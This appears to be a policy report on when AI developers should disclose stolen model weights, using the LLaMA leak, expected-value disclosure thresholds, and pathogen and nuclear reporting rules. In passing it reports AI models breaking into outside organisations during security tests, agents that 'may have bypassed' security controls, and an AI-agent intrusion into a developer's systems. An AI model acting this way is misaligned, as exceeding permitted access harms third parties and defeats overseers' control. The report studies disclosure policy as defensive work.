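The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA language model is the best-known case of restricted weights getting out, although nobody is known to have taken them from Meta's servers. In February, Meta began letting approved researchers download the weights. On 3 March, someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak and continued to share models with researchers.

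Some people expected serious trouble from the leak of Meta's language model. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts."

Three months later, the two senators who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain about the leak, but they cited little misuse. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford built from LLaMA and took down after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA but gave no example of any who had.

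Criminals later adopted models with downloadable weights, but the best-documented cases involve models that companies had released on purpose. *Malla* (2024), a study of AI services sold to criminals, found that some of these services had used an uncensored version of Llama 2 to write malicious code. Meta had made Llama 2 available for anyone to download in July 2023. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The most downloaded model in the study's collection, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B, which was also released deliberately. But at least one of the uncensored models named in the study, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, descends from the original LLaMA.

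So the leak may have done some harm, but nobody seems to have traced a wave of crime to it. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither study set out to follow the leaked copy, and criminals who run a model privately leave little for researchers to find. LLaMA was also far weaker than the models a thief would want now, and Llama 2 replaced it within five months.

The leak is even weaker evidence about announcements. The weights were already available through a public link when journalists wrote about them, so the coverage could have led some readers to find and download them. If a thief kept the weights to himself, readers of an announcement would have no link to look for.

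### What developers already advertise

Developers publicise dangerous abilities long before any theft. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 probably did more to advertise the model's hacking skills than a theft notice would. Anthropic has also announced that people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reported that Moonshot, a Chinese company, claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories for Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Someone looking for a powerful model to misuse can find candidates in launch announcements. If the stolen model is already famous, a theft notice reveals only that a copy exists outside the developer's control.

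This is a good reply to the fear of drawing attention to a model's abilities, but not to the fear of attracting buyers. A criminal who read about Mythos Preview in April couldn't simply buy the weights, but he might look for a seller if he heard that someone had stolen them. The reply also fails if the thief took an unreleased model with abilities that nobody outside the company knew about.

### How many extra attacks would cancel the benefit

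Suppose a public notice lets defenders prevent a share *b* of the damage that attackers would otherwise do, but also attracts new attackers, who would increase the damage by a share *g* if defenders did nothing more. The total damage is (1 + *g*)(1 − *b*) times what it would have been without the notice, so the notice reduces the damage as long as *g* is less than *b*/(1 − *b*). If defenders prevent a fifth of the damage, the new attackers would have to increase it by a quarter to cancel the benefit. If defenders prevent only a twentieth, an increase of about 5% would be enough.

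The developer could also warn defenders privately. In an invented example, a private warning prevents 15% of the damage without drawing more attackers, and a public one prevents 20%. The public notice is then better only if *g*, the increase in potential damage from the attackers it draws, is below 6.25%. No one has measured *g* for a theft of weights, but the example shows that the defenders only a public notice would reach matter more than the total number it reaches.

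A public notice about a stolen hacking model could reach thousands of small organisations that no private warning would, so it could be worthwhile even if it attracted some attackers. For a model that can help make a pathogen, the most useful recipients are a few dozen DNA companies, laboratories and health agencies. Telling everyone else might prevent almost no harm, so even a small increase in the number of attackers would be a good reason not to announce the theft publicly.

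### What to publish and what to leave out

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. For a stolen model, this means considering each detail separately:

| Detail | Who needs it | How it could help an attacker | In a public notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has a copy | All defenders | Buyers may start looking for it | Yes |
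| The model's name | Outside experts and customers | Buyers know what to ask for | Usually |
| Its abilities in general terms | All defenders | Very little if the developer has advertised them | Yes |
| Particular products it can break into | The makers of those products | It gives them a list of targets | No |
| How the thief got in | Other developers | They can copy the method | Only after others have fixed the weakness |
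| File sizes and hashes | Cloud providers | Buyers can check that a copy is genuine | No |
| What to do, and by when | All defenders | Very little | Yes |

The developer can send the details it leaves out to the people who need them in a restricted warning.

Whether to name the model is probably the hardest choice. Leaving the name out might deter a few buyers, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to judge the danger. Withholding details caused a similar problem in 2013, when researchers reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise, but didn't publish its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues recount that this severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment, and that when other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. If a developer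 names a stolen model that it also sells access to, outside experts can test the public version and may find that it is more or less dangerous than the notice suggests. They couldn't test an unreleased model, so naming it would be less useful.

A developer can announce the theft without proving how dangerous the model is. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard when reporting it. The developer could write that its model "can help with some dangerous biological work" without publishing an example or naming a germ.

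Whoever announces the theft can't control what others add. Journalists may look up the model's test results and lead with the most frightening one. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that each citation of an already public hazard may seem nearly harmless but makes dangerous details easier to find. Officials could brief reporters on what to leave out, though some reporters would ignore them.

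### When silence protects people

Silence works best when it hides something attackers could use immediately and are unlikely to discover themselves. Secret software flaws can fit this description. A RAND Corporation analysis of more than 200 of them found that they lasted 6.9 years on average and that different people rarely discovered the same one (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017).

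After a theft of weights, revealing how the thieves got in could help other attackers as long as other developers remain exposed to the same method. Revealing an alarming ability of an unreleased model could also attract attackers. But the developer can announce the theft without disclosing either.

A public announcement is more dangerous if the thief has posted the weights somewhere obscure and almost nobody has noticed. Buyers and curious people would start searching, and some would find the file. The developer should first ask the host to delete it, and wait a few days before announcing the theft if the host is cooperating. When LLaMA leaked, the link spread so fast that waiting would have achieved little. The police and intelligence agencies may also have reasons to want a short delay.

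If the thief has a well-known hacking model on his own machines and the developer has fixed the weakness he used, secrecy protects much less, apart from the developer's reputation. News of the theft may also get out anyway. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that it must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer caught hiding a theft for six months would probably attract more attention than one that published a plain notice in the first week, and would lose the chance to choose which details people heard first.

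## How certain a theft must be before anyone is warned

A developer that wants to publish a plain notice in the first week may not yet know whether anyone has stolen its model weights. It may have only an odd log entry or a stranger's login. The warning may come too late to help if the developer waits for proof, but people will soon stop listening if it warns them about every odd entry.

### Why proof comes late

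A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so investigators depend on records of who opened the files and what left the network. A slow copy can look like ordinary traffic. Sending a terabyte over 30 days takes a steady three megabits a second, less than a typical high-definition video stream. A developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold its weights, but an employee whose job is to move weights between data centres could make a copy during an approved transfer.

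The records may also be gone. EU law requires companies to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. The warning concerns attacks on AI agents, but a developer that kept network records for six months and found an intruder after nine would have the same problem. An intruder with an administrator's password might also delete or alter the records.

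Investigators can often show access but not copying. They may know that a stranger logged into the storage system but not which files he read. If the developer announces that it has "no evidence" of theft, the statement could mean that complete records show no copying or that the developer has no records, so a warning should make clear which is true.

Doubts about what an intruder did can remain even when the intruder reports the break-in, and a spy would disclose far less. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had needed less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's internal systems through other firms' business software. Anthropic replied that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral hadn't accessed source code or weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic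 in 12 hours*. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done inside, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder and 26 when an outsider did. Criminals who demand a ransom lower these figures because they announce themselves.

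Someone who steals weights for a government would have no reason to do that. In 2025 Google's analysts described a spying campaign, which they linked to China, against American organizations including technology companies and law firms. The intruders stayed hidden for 393 days on average. In many cases the victims no longer had logs from when the intruders arrived, so investigators couldn't establish how they got in. If open-weight models catch up with a stolen model in five months, a developer that takes 393 days to notice the theft would notice too late for a warning to be useful.

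AI developers have been slow to notice some of their own accidents too. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests, the first in April 2026. Anthropic discovered this on 24 July, after searching 141,006 test runs, and began telling the victims three days later. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026).

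The search had also missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no further cases as serious. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case, even though it was searching its own records for models that thought they were in a simulation and so had little reason to hide.

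### When a warning is worth sending

Let *p* be the probability that a theft has happened. If it has, an early warning averts harm worth *B*. If it hasn't, the warning is a false alarm and has an extra cost *F*, mainly because people will trust the next warning less. Either way, the warning costs *C*, which includes the hours that recipients spend acting on it. The expected gain from warning is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *C*

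This is positive when

*p* > (*F* + *C*) / (*B* + *F*)

So a warning needs less certainty when it would prevent a lot of harm, and more when it is expensive or a false alarm would do damage. If *C* is larger than *B*, the warning isn't worth sending even if the theft is certain.

Here is an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Limited circle | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted, *B* | 100 | 110 |
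| Extra cost of a false alarm, *F* | 10 | 60 |
| Cost in any case, *C* | 5 | 40 |
| Probability needed | 14% | 59% |

Suppose that before an alarm went off, the developer thought there was a 5% chance of a theft, and that the alarm is 20 times more likely if there has been a theft than if there hasn't. The odds of a theft were 1 to 19 before the alarm and are 20 to 19 after it, which is a probability of about 51%. The developer should warn the circle, because doing so has an expected gain of about $41 million, but not the public, because a public notice has an expected loss of about $13 million.

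The 59% threshold comes from comparing a public notice with silence, but a developer may already have warned the circle by the time it considers a public notice. If it has, the public notice in this example would avert only $10 million more harm and cost at least $35 million more, so it wouldn't be worth sending even if the theft were certain. But if small organisations outside the circle would gain $60 million from the notice, the developer should publish once the probability of theft passed about 77%.

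### Whether to wait for the investigators

A developer's lawyers will often want to wait for the forensic report. Waiting makes sense only if the report could change the decision.

Suppose investigators need two weeks to look for traces of copying. They find traces in 70% of real thefts, and mistake something harmless for copying in 5% of cases where there was no theft. If they find traces, the probability of theft rises from 51% to about 94%. If they find nothing, it falls only to about 25%, because the thief may have covered his tracks. Since 25% is still above the 14% needed to warn the circle, the developer should warn the circle now, whatever the investigators might find. The decision to issue a public notice does depend on the result, so the developer should hold that notice back until the investigators finish.

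A more reliable investigation could be worth waiting for. If it were always right, it would spare the developer every false alarm, and in this example the developer should wait if the delay reduced the benefit of warning the circle by less than about $14 million. That might justify waiting two days for an engineer to check whether somebody had authorised a transfer, but probably not two months for a complete account of the break-in.

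### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has good values for any of these quantities. With no publicly known thefts to count, the 5% is a guess. The table shows the probability of theft after an alarm for different starting points:

| Chance of theft before the alarm | Alarm 5 times likelier under theft | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

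These inputs all seem defensible, but they lead to responses ranging from silence to a public notice. A warning to the circle of a few dozen defenders is justified in eight of the nine cases, while the probability of theft passes the 59% needed for a public notice in only three. The decision to warn the circle is therefore fairly robust to the choice of inputs, unlike the decision to tell everyone.

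The developer can better estimate how strongly an alarm indicates theft. It can check its records for how often the alarm goes off for harmless reasons, and it can hire people to stage mock thefts and count how many go undetected. It must also avoid counting the same clue twice. If one large backup triggers both a storage alarm and a network alarm, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of theft.

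*B* is harder to estimate. If warning the circle would avert only half as much harm as assumed, the threshold rises from 14% to 25%. If the model could help someone start a pandemic and a warning would avert $1 billion of expected harm, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. A developer using that threshold would pass on fairly weak suspicions, which is probably right if the recipients are a few DNA companies that only have to check their customers more strictly.

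The developer also has a reason to underestimate *p*, because news of a theft would hurt it. Outside auditors could help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, which cover model theft among other risks. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. When outside researchers examined the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave them limited records covering six days, and a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own networks fell outside those dates, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Auditors with such limited records can't confirm that nothing else happened.

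### Suspicion, reasonable belief and confirmation

Reporting rules express the required certainty in words. Senators Banks and Grassley asked developers what they would do if they merely suspected a foreign theft. New York and Illinois use "reasonable belief", as does CIRCIA, the federal law on critical infrastructure. Companies often prefer to wait until something is "confirmed". Lawyers rarely attach percentages to these phrases, but in the example a reasonable suspicion would be enough to warn the circle, and a public notice would require a theft to be somewhat more likely than not, so neither decision would require confirmation.

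American health-privacy rules require a hospital to treat unauthorized access to patient records as a breach, even without proof of copying, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Under a similar rule for weights, a developer would have to report a suspected theft if a stranger had access to the weights and the logs were missing, so it would not benefit from keeping poor records.

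OpenAI has used a low standard of certainty for some notices. While reviewing its agents' misbehaviour in 2026, it told dozens of outside organisations about possible problems, starting with cases where its models "may have bypassed" security controls or interfered with a service. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, complained that the company was still releasing information slowly and burying it in Friday-afternoon announcements. A company can notify those affected before it is certain of a problem and still be slow to tell everyone else.

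### What false alarms cost

A developer that warned the circle at exactly 14% would be wrong about six times for each time it was right. People put up with similar rates of false alarms for severe weather. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false.

False alarms do harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with different recent rates of false alarms. Tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation (a common measure of how much the rate varies) higher, probably because people had become less willing to take shelter.

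*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided whether to treat roads against ice. Many false alarms made the volunteers less likely to follow advice, but slightly reducing false alarms made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more. This is evidence for including the probability of theft, such as "about one in two", in a theft notice, though the finding may not apply to a security chief who gets one such notice in five years rather than a forecast every day.

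The example sets *F* at $10 million, roughly the cost of a false alarm that leads a tenth of recipients to ignore a later, genuine warning. If repeated false alarms raised *F* to $30 million, the threshold for warning the circle would rise to about 27%. So a developer, or a coordinator handling warnings from several developers, should count its false alarms and, if there are many, require a higher probability of theft before warning anyone.

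Public false alarms are also hard to correct. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". He was repeating what the head of the National Security Agency had told him about an authorised test. Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist, quoted Warner accurately, but social media users presented the quotation as news of a real breach. Joshi clarified the context on 21 June, ten days after Warner spoke (IBTimes UK, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*). Warner's remark itself went uncorrected for twelve days, until an unnamed official said that the model had found weaknesses within hours but hadn't necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

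### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The small group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better test, because the developer actually had to work out what the intruders had reached. The public learned of the access on 21 April from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), whose source asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was close to certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the source also claimed the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

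Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that it may have learned of the access from journalists. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no sign "so far" of a breach beyond the vendor. According to VKTR, Anthropic hadn't confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities.

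None of this ruled out a theft of weights, but it gave little reason to suspect one, because the contractor's login apparently let the group use the model but not copy it. If there was a 1% chance before Bloomberg's report that somebody had copied the weights, and the report doubled it, the chance would still be only about 2%, far too low to warn hospitals in the example above.

By contrast, the unauthorised access was nearly certain, and a private warning about it would have had almost no downside. Other developers that used the same contractor could have checked their own accounts, and so could customers of Mercor, an AI training start-up whose earlier data breach had helped the group locate the model. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic warned them.

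Because Anthropic had said so little, outsiders guessed. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, reasoned that if a random online group had got in, the model had "already been breached by China". He inferred this from how easy the access looked and had no evidence of a Chinese break-in. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) carried more practical advice, that companies should examine their AI suppliers more closely and prepare for software flaws to be discovered faster.

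Anthropic could have left less room for guessing by separating what it knew from what it didn't. A notice might have read as follows, though the details here are invented:

> People outside the approved group have used this model through a contractor's account. We closed the account this morning. The account let them send requests to the model but gave no access to its weights. Our storage records for this month are complete and show no copying. The contractor's records cover only the past ten days, so we don't yet know everything these people asked the model to do. We will publish an update on Friday, even if we have learned nothing new.

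### Warning in stages

If the required certainty depends on who receives the warning, the developer can start with a small group and widen it as the evidence improves:

| Stage | Typical evidence | Who hears | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible theft | Unexplained access or an odd transfer | The government and a few dozen defenders | Cheap steps that are easy to reverse |
| Probable theft | Traces of copying | Everyone in the affected sectors, then the public | More expensive steps, such as splitting up networks |
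| Confirmed theft | The model turns up somewhere else | Everyone | Whatever the thief's identity now makes urgent |
| Withdrawn | A harmless explanation, or several thorough searches that find nothing | Everyone who received an earlier notice | Stop the extra work |

False alarms do less harm when the response matches the strength of the evidence. If a possible theft turns out not to have happened, a hospital that spent an afternoon testing its backups has lost much less than one that cancelled operations to rebuild its network.

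Each notice should give the date of the next update, so that recipients don't mistake silence for reassurance. Corrections should go to everyone who received the original and state what has changed. Anthropic did this reasonably well in its September account of its models' break-ins, which added the fourth case and explained that the first search had missed it partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly. OpenAI also said it would update its published summaries as it learned more. A developer that promises corrections from the start can send the first notice sooner.

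Withdrawing a warning requires its own threshold. Once recipients have done the work, most of *C* has already been incurred, so the developer should compare *p* with *F*/(*B* + *F*), which is about 9% in the example if the other two figures haven't changed. One search that finds nothing leaves the probability at 25%. A second, independent search that also finds nothing lowers it to just under 10%, and a third to about 3%, so the developer would withdraw the warning after the third. But if all the searches relied on the same incomplete logs, the developer would learn almost nothing from the later ones.

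The withdrawal of a warning should also be reversible. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. An all-clear could work the same way. Suppose a developer withdrew a warning because it found no copying in its storage logs. If it later learned that an intruder could have edited those logs, it should tell the recipients that day that the all-clear no longer holds.

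## What holders of pathogens and nuclear material must report

In the United States, laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens must report a vial as soon as they can't account for it, even if they aren't sure it was stolen. Companies that hold radioactive material have similar duties. These reports are required even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the American state laws on AI require one only after an injury. The pathogen rule has been in force since 2003, long enough to show how often missing vials turn out to have been stolen.

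### The rule for dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or crops. Anthrax, Ebola and ricin are on it. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 organisations were registered to hold them at the end of 2024, and 8,902 people had approval to handle them. The CDC runs the programme jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture.

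*§ 73.19 Notification of theft, loss, or release*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who discovers the theft or loss of a select agent to immediately notify the CDC or APHIS and the appropriate law-enforcement agencies. They must report it even if they have since found the material or know who took it. Matching rules cover livestock and crop diseases. A "loss" means that the holder can't account for something, so a laboratory must report missing material even if it doesn't suspect theft.

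The first report can be a phone call or an email giving the name and strain of the agent, roughly how much is missing, and when and where it disappeared. The holder then has seven days to send in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, whose instructions require the holder to state whether it told the FBI, whether it has recovered the material, and how long the material was missing.

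The public doesn't normally see these forms, because Congress exempted them from freedom-of-information requests. The CDC (2017) cited the same law when it removed passages from the programme's reports to Congress before releasing them. Those reports give yearly totals and brief explanations, and they arrive late. The first covers incidents from February 2003 onwards but is dated November 2007, and the report for 2014 is dated February 2016.

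If the release of a germ from a laboratory threatens public health, the law also requires the health secretary to notify state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. This part of the law doesn't require a warning after a theft, though officials may still give one.

### How many missing vials were stolen

The CDC's reports to Congress list 155 possible losses between February 2003 and the end of 2015 and no confirmed thefts, though a few cases were still open when the reports were sent. Most of the possible losses came from bad record-keeping or from samples that staff had thrown away without recording it. Of the 28 in the first four years, two were late deliveries and three involved infected mice, which investigators believed other mice had eaten or staff had accidentally sterilised with the bedding.

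A shipment of plague bacteria bound for a military laboratory in 2003 ended up in Belgium, where it was safely incinerated, according to Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007). In 2007 a courier apparently damaged another package and threw it out with the rubbish.

Later figures are similar. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) counted eight losses and no thefts for 2018, and the FBI found no criminal link in any of the losses. In 2024 there were nine losses. The holder recovered the material in one, and the other eight were record-keeping problems.

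If one loss in 50 had been a theft, the chance of finding none among 155 would be about 4%. So the true share of thefts is probably below 2%, provided investigators would have recognised one.

A laboratory might not notice a theft, because someone who takes a tiny sample of bacteria can grow more and leave the original vial in the freezer. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a flask at an American army laboratory, although a scientific review found the genetic evidence less conclusive than the government had claimed. No missing vial had pointed investigators to the flask. Laboratories may also choose not to report. HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the health department's inspector general, describes a concern that laboratories with nothing to report for years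 may be under-reporting and may be riskier than those that report regularly.

### The missing plague vials at Texas Tech

The best-known report of missing pathogens came about three weeks before the counting started. In January 2003, little more than a year after the anthrax letters, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of federal agents went to Lubbock to search, officials briefed President Bush, and the story was on the national news within a day or so.

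The search ended when Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew it, saying that he didn't know what had happened to them and that the FBI had persuaded him to sign. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts, most of them about research money and some about a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He went to prison for two years. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the vials.

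Reporting the vials was right, and a quick search was a reasonable response to 30 missing vials of plague. But a scientist who watched the case might well delay reporting missing vials of his own while he recounted them, and an engineer who found an odd transfer of model weights could hesitate too. A reporting rule for AI should therefore protect people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong, without protecting anyone who lies to investigators.

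### Radioactive material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which, with the states, licenses most civilian uses of radioactive material in the United States, sets reporting deadlines that depend on how dangerous the missing material is. The general rule in the Code of Federal Regulations is *§ 20.2201 Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*. *§ 74.11 Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft* covers material that could be used in a nuclear weapon, and *§ 30.55 Tritium reports* covers a radioactive form of hydrogen.

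| What has happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| A holder of at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 discovers a loss or theft | One hour |
| At least 1,000 times the reference quantity of a material is missing, and people outside the site could be exposed | Immediately |
| More than 10 times the reference quantity is still missing | 30 days |
| Somebody has tried, or seems to have tried, to steal more than 10 curies of tritium | "Promptly" |

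The reference quantity differs for each material. For cobalt-60, which hospitals have long used to treat cancer, it is a millionth of a curie. The holder must therefore report immediately if a thousandth of a curie is missing and outsiders could be exposed.

Under the general rule, the holder must file a written report within 30 days of the call. The report must describe the material, how it disappeared, where it probably is, who may have been exposed, and what the holder is doing to recover it and prevent a repeat. If the holder later learns anything important, it must report that within 30 days of learning it.

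The NRC is much more open than the pathogen programme. It posts most of these reports on its website as event notices, usually within days, where police, scrap dealers and neighbours can read them. It can withhold security details. A typical notice names the material and the place, and often includes a standard sentence on how badly the missing amount could hurt someone. Many notices concern small industrial gauges that went missing with a contractor's pickup truck.

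### The stolen truck in Mexico

On 2 December 2013, at a petrol station north of Mexico City, armed men stole a truck that was taking a radiotherapy machine from a hospital in Tijuana to a waste store. The machine contained about 3,000 curies of cobalt-60, three million times the amount whose theft can require an immediate call in the United States. Mexico informed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which announced the theft on 4 December and warned that the cobalt could be extremely dangerous outside its shielding.

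Searchers found the radioactive source that day in a field some 40 kilometres from the petrol station. The thieves had apparently wanted the truck, but somebody had taken the source out of its shielding. Police kept people away until specialists secured it about a week later. Doctors examined several people for radiation exposure, but nobody is known to have died.

It isn't clear that publicity helped anyone find the cobalt, since the authorities were already looking. But it was plainly sensible to tell the thieves what they had, and to tell anyone who came across a strange metal container to leave it alone and call the police.

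### Telling other countries

Mexico's report went to the IAEA quickly because the agency runs an emergency centre for such cases. The IAEA also keeps the Incident and Trafficking Database, in which more than 140 countries take part voluntarily. Each has a contact who reports thefts, losses and smuggling. The agency shares these reports with the other participating countries but gives the public only totals. From 1993 to the end of 2024, countries confirmed about 4,390 incidents and linked about 350 of them, or 8%, to trafficking or malicious use. In the rest, they found no such link or couldn't tell.

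The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material goes further by creating a legal duty. Under Article 5, a state that learns of a theft of nuclear material, or a credible threat of one, must take appropriate steps to inform "as soon as possible" other states it believes are concerned. It should also tell international organisations where appropriate. Article 6 requires states to protect information that others give them in confidence.

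The Convention covers only plutonium and certain kinds of uranium in civilian use, so it didn't apply to the Mexican cobalt and wouldn't apply to a stolen warhead. It sets no fixed deadline for reporting, and the reporting state decides which other states are concerned.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

When a laboratory counts its vials, errors are fairly harmless, because a clerk's mistake looks like a theft and somebody checks. An inventory of model weights is more likely to miss a real theft, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. In this respect weights are more like bacteria, which can be grown from a small sample, than like cobalt. The 155 losses without a confirmed theft are weak evidence of how often anyone will steal a model.

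Recovering stolen weights may also do less to end the danger than recovering physical material. In 2008 American investigators found one missing package of pathogens within five hours and another within three days. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company that loses a fairly large radioactive source in transit to call the NRC again as soon as it recovers the source, and by then the danger is more or less over. But if police seize a drive with stolen weights, other copies may remain. A report about stolen weights could therefore leave out most of the details the NRC requires about recovery and instead cover who might be running the model and where.

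The Mexican thieves probably didn't know what was in the truck, which put them in danger. Anyone who steals the weights of a frontier model knows what he has, and the files won't hurt him. So the strongest reason for the announcement in Mexico doesn't apply to him, though it does apply to people who hold a stolen model without knowing it, such as a cloud provider whose customer is running one or a company whose servers a thief has hijacked. They are in roughly the same position as the farmer with cobalt in his field, but most of them could be warned privately.

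The public could also act on the news from Mexico. Anyone could follow the advice not to touch the metal container, and only people in one part of the country needed it. A stolen model can be used against a hospital on another continent, and no instruction that simple would protect the patients.

### What a rule for weights could borrow

Pathogen holders must report any pathogen they can't account for, whatever the reason. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report any time they can't account for access to their weights, without having to show that a theft occurred. Reportable events would include an unexplained transfer or a gap in the logs of the system where the weights are stored.

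Most such reports would be false alarms, but an agency could handle them. The pathogen programme received 282 reports of losses and releases in 2024. If ten AI developers each reported five unexplained events a year, the agency would get 50, or about one a week. It shouldn't pass them all on to hospitals, though, because if only 2% were real, hospitals would get 49 false alarms for each real theft.

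It should be easy to work out whom to notify, even in the middle of the night. An NRC licensee calls an operations centre. Old APHIS/CDC instructions told laboratories to report some agents to both agencies, but the current rules let them choose either one. An American AI developer might have to work out which of several state offices to notify, and none of them has experience with AI comparable to the CDC's long experience with pathogens. A single federal office could take the first report and tell the states itself. It would need staff who understood models well enough to judge a report, and a firm duty to consider warning others.

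A rule for weights could also set deadlines by danger, as the NRC does. The developer's own safety tests would be a better measure of danger than the number of weights, since a small new model can be more capable than a large old one. The theft of a model that had shown it could build working exploits without help might require a call within an hour, and the theft of a weaker one within a few days. The office and the developer should agree on the model's category before release, so that they don't have to argue about it after a theft.

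For a British or Japanese hospital, Article 5 would be the most valuable provision to copy, because the hospital's government currently has no right to be told about a theft from an American developer. A similar agreement on AI could require a state to warn others within a few days of a probable theft. It would need careful wording, because a stolen hacking model could be used against almost any country, whereas it is fairly clear which countries are concerned when stolen uranium has to cross particular borders. Governments might also claim that their best models are military and therefore exempt, as nuclear weapons are.

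A harder problem is that one of the states in the agreement may be the thief. The Convention partly deals with this by letting the reporting state decide whom to tell, so it can leave out a country it suspects. But the more countries it tells, the more likely the suspect is to find out, and a government still watching the thief may want to delay telling even its allies.

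## What happened when companies kept breaches secret

A laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax doesn't get to decide whether to report it. An AI developer whose weights were stolen often would. Four well-documented cases show what companies have done with that choice:

| Company | When it knew | When the public knew | Delay | What ended the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 19 July 2011 | 30 August 2011 | Six weeks | A Gmail user in Iran |
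| Yahoo (2014 theft) | December 2014 | September 2016 | 21 months | A review after a hacker claimed to be selling user data |
| Uber | November 2016 | November 2017 | A year | A new chief executive |
| OpenAI | By April 2023 | July 2024 | 15 months | The New York Times |

Intruders stole personal data from Yahoo and Uber and some internal discussions from OpenAI. At DigiNotar, an intruder forged web certificates that could be used to spy on people. None of the four companies lost model weights. In three of the four cases, the breach stopped being secret only because of someone outside the company.

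### Yahoo

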